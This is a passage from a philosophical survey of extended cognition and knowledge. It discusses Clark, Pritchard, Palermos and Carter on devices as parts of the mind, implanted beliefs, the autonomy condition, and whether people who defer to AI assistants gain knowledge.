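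Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, replies that this depends on whether the scanner is part of Sissi's cognitive system. If it is, the extended Sissi has a new ability and deserves credit for using it. If it isn't, the case shows at most that embedded cognition can give people knowledge without credit. Either way, the case doesn't show that extended cognition conflicts with the idea that knowers deserve credit. Wheeler suspects that credit may not be strictly necessary for knowledge, but he expects exceptions like Sissi to be unusual. Someone who looks up a fact on a phone, for example, still has to choose a good source and understand it.

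The case is also less troubling under Pritchard's weak condition. Sissi recognised the gun herself, and this may be a significant contribution even if the scanner deserves more of the credit.

Wheeler then asks what makes a resource a person's own. Calvisius Sabinus was a rich Roman with a terrible memory who bought slaves, had them memorise poetry, and believed that he knew whatever they knew. Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right to connect credit with ownership, but had the wrong kind of ownership in mind. The right kind is functional integration, in which the resource works with the rest of the person's cognitive system in the right way. This excludes the slaves, but the test depends mostly on what counts as "the right way". Wheeler rejects Rupert's formal measure of integration, partly because it would keep all cognition inside the body, and suggests something like the trust and glue conditions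 might replace it. People who disagree about whether Sissi's scanner is part of her mind will therefore disagree about whether she owns its contribution.

### Clark's dilemma

Clark found a tension in the attempt to combine extended minds with knowledge through ability. He noticed that Pritchard had changed the story of Otto so that Otto realises his memory is failing and deliberately starts a notebook to make up for it, which shows how much he cares about the truth. Clark and Chalmers had left this out on purpose, because people usually just remember things without inspecting their memory and deciding to trust it. The more Otto examines his notebook as an object that might be wrong, the less it resembles memory and the more it resembles a tool. But if he never examines it, he seems to lack the care that would make its contents his knowledge, so he apparently can't have both an extended mind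 and extended knowledge.

Clark's solution is that the brain does the checking without the person noticing. He relies on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects its errors. The brain also estimates how reliable each source of information is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. In fog, for example, it relies less on sight. According to the theory, the brain learns these weightings by trial and error, and the person need not be aware of them.

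Clark applies this to Temp. Suppose the helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp might notice that his plans go wrong on Wednesdays and stop trusting the thermometer on those days, and Clark thinks Temp would then meet Pritchard's weak condition. Suppose instead that Temp notices nothing, but his brain learns to connect signs that it is Wednesday with bad readings, so that he looks at the thermometer and doesn't register the number. If the helper switched to Tuesdays, his brain would gradually adjust. In the same way, Otto's brain can learn how far to rely on his notebook while Otto uses it without thinking about whether to trust it.

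Palermos had already moved in this direction in a 2014 paper, where he argued that people may trust an integrated ability as long as they would notice if something went wrong. Clark thinks even this requirement is too strong if "notice" means becoming consciously aware.

Unconscious monitoring would resolve the dilemma, because it doesn't turn the notebook into an object of attention. But it doesn't solve Temp's original problem, because on the other six days the room still follows the thermometer. Temp's brain has learned when the readings are right, but they are right only because of the helper. The monitoring may also be unreliable. Clark cites research on implicit bias as evidence that people can learn associations without being aware of them, but such biases also show that unconscious learning can lead people away from the truth. And a brain can learn to distrust a source only if it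 can detect the consequences of the source's errors. If Otto's notebook contains a false date for a battle, he may never find out.

Clark thinks conscious checking can be useful. If a calculator gives a result far from my rough estimate, I can ask whether I pressed the wrong key or the calculator is broken. He thinks we should be cautious in this way with new technology, although doing so temporarily makes the technology less a part of us. Other philosophers have continued to examine how much knowledge can depend on processes below awareness. *Is a subpersonal epistemology possible?*, Naeem's 2020 Edinburgh doctoral thesis, reconsiders cognitive integration with this question in mind. Rupert's CV at the University of Colorado lists a book on the subject with Carter, *Epistemology in the Subpersonal Vale*, as under contract.

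### Knowing the whole phone book

Cognitive bloat becomes a more serious worry if people can know things through a device they use without thinking about it. *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014) argues that people who make mobile internet access part of their routines would already have millions of beliefs, including the birth dates of Moroccan politicians and the coordinates of villages in southern Indonesia.

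People seem to leave some remembering to their devices. In a 2011 experiment by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, which Wheeler discusses, participants typed forty trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The researchers told half of them that the computer would save the statements and half that it would delete them. In each group, they asked half the participants to try to remember what they typed. This request made no significant difference, but people who expected the computer to delete the statements remembered more. As Wheeler points out, these results don't show whether people know the saved facts or only know how to find them. They know the facts if the computer is part of their memory, but otherwise they only know where to look.

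Palermos thinks his interaction condition prevents bloat, since a phone book gives people numbers but doesn't respond to them. The condition is less effective at ruling out search engines, because a user types a question, reads the results, changes the question and tries again, which is a two-way exchange.

In *Varieties of Cognitive Integration* (2020), Carter and Kallestrup propose a cluster of conditions for integration, because they doubt that any single list of necessary and sufficient conditions could cover every device and every kind of thinking. Integration is then a matter of degree. Other things being equal, a device that meets more of the conditions is more integrated, but some conditions count for more in some cases. Three of the conditions are Clark's trust and glue conditions. The others are that the person endorsed the information when it went into the device, accepts that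 the device is part of how they form or keep beliefs, and endorses it as reliable. The last condition matters for knowledge in particular, which Carter and Kallestrup think requires more integration than belief does.

Carter and Kallestrup test this on a version of Telo who carries his phone book everywhere and trusts it completely. He meets Clark's three conditions, so on Clark's account he seems to believe every number in it already. They say he doesn't, because he never endorsed the numbers, and past endorsement matters a great deal in cases of memory. Since knowledge requires belief, he doesn't know them all either. He can still come to know them one at a time by looking them up.

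This is a sensible verdict, but it depends mostly on the requirement of past endorsement, and Clark and Chalmers doubted that belief requires it. Carter and Kallestrup admit that other theories could adopt the same conditions, and claim only that theirs can apply them more flexibly. They say that no particular number of conditions must be met for a device to be integrated, but they also say that Telo's phone book isn't integrated enough for belief. Without a rule for weighting the conditions, this flexibility makes it hard to tell whether the theory explains our judgements about such cases or is merely adjusted to fit them.

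In their most difficult case, a man with Alzheimer's has a chip in his brain, the Memoraid, that stores and retrieves information just as his memory used to. He can't tell the difference. His family had it implanted while he slept and never told him. Carter and Kallestrup grant that the chip does the same job for him as the notebook does for Otto. But because he doesn't know it is there, they count it as much less integrated into his memory than the notebook is into Otto's. They also deny that it gives him knowledge, because, like TrueTemp, he doesn't know where his beliefs come from.

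This is hard to reconcile with what they said earlier about Inga's silicon chip. If the surgeon had fitted it secretly, it would be odd to say that she no longer knew where the museum was. People also don't generally need to be right about where their memories are stored. Aristotle thought the heart did much of what we now attribute to the brain, and he could still know things by remembering them. Carter and Kallestrup reply that ordinary memory is one of a few basic ways of forming beliefs, which need no special endorsement, while the chip is a new addition. But the device was also new to Pritchard's man from the coma at first, and after three years it no longer seemed to matter that he had never heard of it.

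## Implanted beliefs and AI assistants: what Carter asked after the project

If a phone or laptop can be part of someone's thinking, schools and courts may have to treat it differently. Members of the Edinburgh group considered both cases. Carter later considered a stranger case, in which a surgeon implants knowledge directly.

### Exams and broken laptops

Mark Dawe, the chief executive of the exam board OCR, suggested letting pupils use Google in GCSEs and A-levels, which pupils in England take at around 16 and 18. Chris McGovern of the Campaign for Real Education called this "nonsense", arguing that exams have to test what children carry in their heads. Palermos and Pritchard (2015), in *To Google, or Not to Google, During Exams*, took Dawe's side, with reservations. They pointed out that pupils are already allowed to use pen and paper for long multiplication in exams.

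They set two conditions in *Should Students Use the Web During Exams?*, the version in The Philosophers' Magazine. The source has to be reliable, and the pupil has to be alert to signs that something is wrong with the source or the information. They worried about the reliability of search engines, since commercial motives can push some results up and others down. They thought Wikipedia was more reliable because anyone can correct it. The second condition also requires some understanding. They didn't quite understand the claim that there are seven dimensions besides space-time, so they said they didn't know it, whether they looked it up or remembered it.

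This seems too strict. A patient can know from her doctor that she has a certain disease even if its name means almost nothing to her. The question of knowledge also doesn't settle what the policy should be. A pupil may well know what she has just looked up, but an examiner can still ban looking things up to find out what she can do without help.

The second case is deliberate damage to a device. In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), Carter and Palermos argued that this is plausibly an assault, and not just damage to property, if the device is properly integrated with the rest of a person's cognitive system. They reasoned that anyone who deliberately harms a part of a person that supports her mental faculties assaults her, and that an integrated device can be such a part.

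Carter and Palermos take the second premise from extended cognition without defending it, so their conclusion holds only if extended cognition is true. The conclusion also depends on what counts as part of a person. They cite a UK legal precedent that bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They read this as defining those parts by what they do rather than what they are made of. But the precedent lists organs, the nervous system and the brain, and a judge could accept that a laptop is part of someone's thinking while denying that it is part of her body.

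Their most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, a British artist who was born unable to see colours and has a device in his skull that turns them into sounds. In 2012, police at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off his head. If they had scrambled his colours without touching the rest of him, it would be odd to treat this like breaking a camera. But most people would probably count a device in someone's skull as part of his body whatever they think about extended cognition, so the example does little to support the same conclusion about laptops.

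Carter and Palermos imagine two laptop owners who install the same program, in which a hacker has planted malware. One has a new laptop, while the other has spent two years arranging folders, shortcuts and settings. Carter and Palermos count only the second owner as a victim of assault. Their test for integration is continuous two-way interaction, but the first owner also types, reads and types again. The second owner differs mainly in having habits that depend on the laptop's setup, so habit seems to explain their verdict better than interaction does.

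They accept that an owner with a good backup can replace a laptop within hours. But they reply that the worry then applies to online accounts and backups, so companies such as Google and Apple may owe their users more than the law has assumed. They conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, objects that extended assault may be only a change of terminology. If it is more than that, it rests on the mistaken idea that our ethical right against assault protects us more strongly than our right against property damage. The objection has some force. If someone wipes the phone that a person with dementia uses in place of her memory, the harm lies in what she can no longer do, and we can recognise how serious that is without deciding whether the phone was part of her. Palermos's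 book on the legal questions, *Cyborg Rights* (2025), also covers mental privacy and freedom of thought, according to its New Books Network page.

### Better and better implants

*Autonomous Knowledge*, Carter's 2022 book, is about implanting beliefs in a mind. If devices can be part of a knower, and knowledge is true belief from a reliable ability, then a surgeon could apparently give people knowledge by fitting the right device, without any thinking on their part. The same puzzle arises for Otto. Suppose a friend secretly writes a true address in Otto's notebook. If the notebook is part of his memory, Otto may know the address before he reads it.

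Carter's main examples are versions of TrueTemp, the man with a thermometer in his head. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, a chapter Carter wrote before the book came out, he tests explanations of why TrueTemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer thought TrueTemp doesn't know because he lacks the belief that his temperature beliefs are reliable. Carter therefore imagines a better implant, the TempucompDeluxe, which also gives TrueTemp that belief and makes him base his temperature belief on it. TrueTemp still doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the new belief came from the same device in the same way.

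John Greco and Pritchard explained the case differently: the thermometer isn't integrated with the rest of TrueTemp's thinking. Greco holds that a way of forming beliefs is integrated only if it is sensitive to the person's other ways of forming them. Carter responds with the TempucompSUPER-Deluxe, an imagined device that integrates itself by rewiring TrueTemp. TrueTemp now has an ability, but the device compels him to use it, and Carter thinks TrueTemp still doesn't know the temperature.

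Carter observes that whatever further reason or reliable process a theory requires, someone can imagine an implant that supplies it. He concludes that knowledge must also meet a different kind of condition. As Tweedt puts it in a review of *Autonomous Knowledge*, the knowledge must be the person's own, not something an external device compels.

The last implant is hard to make sense of, though. If TrueTemp's new ability is sensitive to his other ways of forming beliefs, he should doubt the reading when he sees ice on the pavement. If he can't doubt it, the device isn't integrated in Greco's sense. Carter could say that the ability is sensitive in general but that the device overrides it this time. But then it is doubtful that the belief comes from the ability, and Greco and Pritchard can explain why he doesn't know.

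### Carter's autonomy condition

Carter adapts his condition from Alfred Mele's work on autonomy, which first says what compulsion is and then defines autonomy as its absence. In the final version, which Schwengerer reproduces in *Partially Autonomous Belief*, a belief is autonomous in the way that knowledge requires if and only if its history is free of compulsion. Its history involves compulsion if and only if both of the following are true:

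- the person acquired the belief in a way that "bypasses or pre-empts" her cognitive competences;
- because of this bypassing or pre-emption, she is unable to "easily enough shed" the belief.

Most people couldn't stop believing that two and two make four, but Carter counts that belief as autonomous if they reached it through their own abilities. He also counts an implanted belief as autonomous if the person can easily give it up. He calls his view externalist because it makes autonomy depend on a belief's history. Two people could therefore have identical minds today, yet a belief they share could be autonomous for only one of them.

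To show that the second clause matters, Carter describes a TrueTemp who can easily drop his temperature belief. He examines it, discovers that the device is reliable, and decides to keep the belief. He does seem to know the temperature. But unlike the original TrueTemp, this man can give up the belief and also has good evidence for it. Without the evidence, it is much less clear that he knows. Carter can reply that autonomy is only one condition on knowledge and that a man without the evidence fails another. But the original TrueTemp may have failed that other condition too, and then we don't need autonomy to explain why he doesn't know.

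Carter first wrote the condition in terms of bypassing a person's faculties. He changed it because of the case of Julian, who is too lazy to study and lets a team implant facts about aeronautics to make him "NASA material". The team lets him look into each fact first and reject any he doubts, but he is extremely drunk and approves them all. In another version he is sober but knows little about the subject, and the team rushes him and won't let him look anything up. Julian uses his faculties in both versions, but not well enough for the beliefs to be autonomous.

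Carter therefore speaks of competences, in Sosa's sense. An archer's competence requires skill, being in a fit state to use it, and suitable conditions, such as enough light. Julian is not in a fit state in the first version, and his conditions are unsuitable in the second.

Carter thinks that choosing the device doesn't help either, so TrueTemp wouldn't know the temperature any better if he had paid for the operation himself. Choice does affect responsibility, since someone who deliberately takes hallucinogenic drugs and then drives is responsible for the crash, unlike someone whose drink was spiked.

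The condition is easier to meet for the man whose family secretly gave him a memory chip, the Memoraid. Carter and Kallestrup denied that he knows what it stores. But if he learned those facts in the ordinary way, the chip only keeps beliefs he acquired through his own competences. A lack of autonomy then can't be the reason he doesn't know them.

Schwengerer argues that a belief can also partially bypass someone's competences. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Lima is in Peru" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants, who were told the study was about reaction times, more often judged the easy-to-read statements true. In 2000, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people rated "Woes unite foes" as more accurate than "Woes unite enemies", at least when nobody had warned them about the effect of rhyme.

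A statement's colour and rhyme have nothing to do with its truth, so responding to them can't be part of a competence for finding the truth. But people also use their memory and judgement when they assess such statements. Schwengerer concludes that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a partially autonomous belief is only sometimes knowledge. This makes the autonomy condition more realistic, but it also settles fewer cases, because almost any belief may depend partly on how easy it was to take in.

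### Pritchard's objections

Pritchard replied in 2023 that knowledge doesn't need a separate autonomy condition. He first objects that theories based on ability can already exclude engineered knowledge if we understand extended knowledge properly. A device extends someone's knowledge only when it becomes part of her cognitive agency, so installing it isn't enough. This is consistent with his earlier view of the man who wakes from a coma with a temperature sensor.

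Pritchard's second objection is that Carter uses "belief" too broadly. In everyday speech, we count delusions as beliefs. Pritchard thinks that knowledge requires a narrower kind, which he calls "K-apt belief", and that implanted beliefs aren't of this kind. This would rule out engineered knowledge on any theory of knowledge. But he has to say what makes a belief K-apt. If part of the answer is that it must come from the person's own thinking, he has moved the autonomy condition into the definition of belief instead of doing without it.

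Pritchard also expects Carter to say that a belief implanted in someone can't become autonomous later, because all that matters is how she acquired it. Pritchard disagrees, because he thinks the belief becomes her own once she has integrated it with the rest of what she thinks.

The two may be closer on this than they seem. Suppose a woman wakes up with an implanted belief that Lima is in Peru. She later visits Lima, reads about its history and makes Peruvian friends. She still can't easily give up the belief, but now the reason is that she has so much evidence for it. Carter's second clause requires that the bypassing keep her from giving up the belief, and it no longer does. So he can agree that her belief has become autonomous, even though it was implanted.

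Carter replied to his critics in the journal *Inquiry* in 2026. The objection about ability seems the most serious, because he needs a new condition only if an implant could satisfy all the old ones.

### Deferring to machines

Since the book, Carter has written more about machines that people consult and instruct. His University of Glasgow page lists, among other publications, *Digital Knowledge* (2024), *Can AI believe?* (2024), with Oscar Piedrahita, and two articles from 2026: *Virtuous deferral*, with Kallestrup, and *Who acts when the machine decides?*, on intentional action and AI agents.

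Some of this interest goes back to the Extended Knowledge Project in Edinburgh, which hoped to help design search engines and online encyclopedias whose output would amount to knowledge. But deferring to a machine differs from extended knowledge. To defer is to accept an answer on someone else's authority instead of working it out. That normally means treating the source as separate from oneself, so a person who remembers her own address isn't deferring to her memory.

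Sosa has argued that deference suits practical questions, such as when a train leaves, but that on questions of value we want to understand the answer for ourselves. Kallestrup and Cavasin, in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, find this division too simple. They argue that the theory of knowledge also applies to questions of value, and that the ethics of inquiry matters just as much for practical questions.

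In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange counts some AI systems as authorities because they are very reliable and much better than their users at a task. On the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, a user should replace her own reasons with such a system's answer instead of weighing the two together. Critics of the same view about human experts worry that it makes people uncritical and entrenches mistakes. Lange argues that these worries are greater with AI, because its workings are opaque and it gives few signs when it fails.

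Carter's autonomy condition allows even this much deference. A user who sets her own reasons aside may be pre-empting her competences, but her belief is still autonomous because she can usually drop the answer as soon as she has cause to. In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy go further, arguing that the kind of autonomy worth valuing requires depending on other people, tools and technology.

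### Notebook or informant?

Suppose a woman consults an AI assistant all day and usually accepts its answers. The assistant easily meets Clark's trust and glue conditions. But it composes each answer when she asks, whereas Otto wrote his notebook entry before he needed it. She had no earlier entry to believe or endorse, so by Carter and Kallestrup's standard of past endorsement, the assistant isn't part of her memory. An assistant that stores her own notes and returns them unchanged is much more like Otto's notebook.

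She and the assistant respond to each other, which may seem to bring it closer to meeting Palermos's condition. But Jenny could also have asked the stranger which church he meant and whether to turn before or after it, and that wouldn't have made him part of her mind. Palermos could insist that the interaction be continuous, as it is between Travis and his tactile aid, but then taking turns with an assistant may not qualify either.

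Jenny's stranger is therefore the better comparison for most of what an assistant does. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, starts from the similar idea that AI systems can act much like human experts and advisers, so we have to decide which of them to rely on, as we do with people. If the comparison holds, users can learn a great deal from an assistant without it being part of their minds.

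However, they may find it harder than Jenny did to earn their share of the credit, because an assistant can write a false answer as clearly and confidently as a true one. If the experiments on colour and rhyme are a guide, clear writing may make users more inclined to believe the false answer. A user who knows the subject can still spot mistakes, and one who doesn't can check the answer elsewhere. Someone who hurriedly accepts answers because they sound plausible is more like the sober Julian, although she can give them up more easily than he can.

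The assistant's provider can also change it without her noticing. Even if her brain learns when to trust it, as Clark suggested, an old model's mistakes may be a poor guide to a new one's, and she may rely on the assistant for some time before she finds out. Otto has a similar problem only if someone tampers with his notebook.

When an assistant acts for her, a further question is whether she has the control a person needs to do something intentionally. Many philosophers explain this control by what the person knows while acting, and they usually assume that such knowledge is entirely inside the head. Carter and Andrada (2024) challenge that assumption in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, arguing that these theories fit extended cognition better than people have realised. This paper is the clearest link between Carter's early work and his later interest in action.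 His current project on know-how (2025 to 2030) also explores the idea that know-how gives people control for which they deserve credit. He intends the project to cover both biological and artificial intelligence.

Suppose the woman asks her assistant to book the cheapest train to Glasgow, and it books the 6.15. She has intentionally bought a cheap ticket, but it is less clear that she intentionally chose the 6.15, since she didn't know about that train. If the assistant were part of her, its selection might count as hers. But it seems more like a travel agent, because she controlled the instruction and not the choice of train, at least until she sees the booking and decides whether to keep it.
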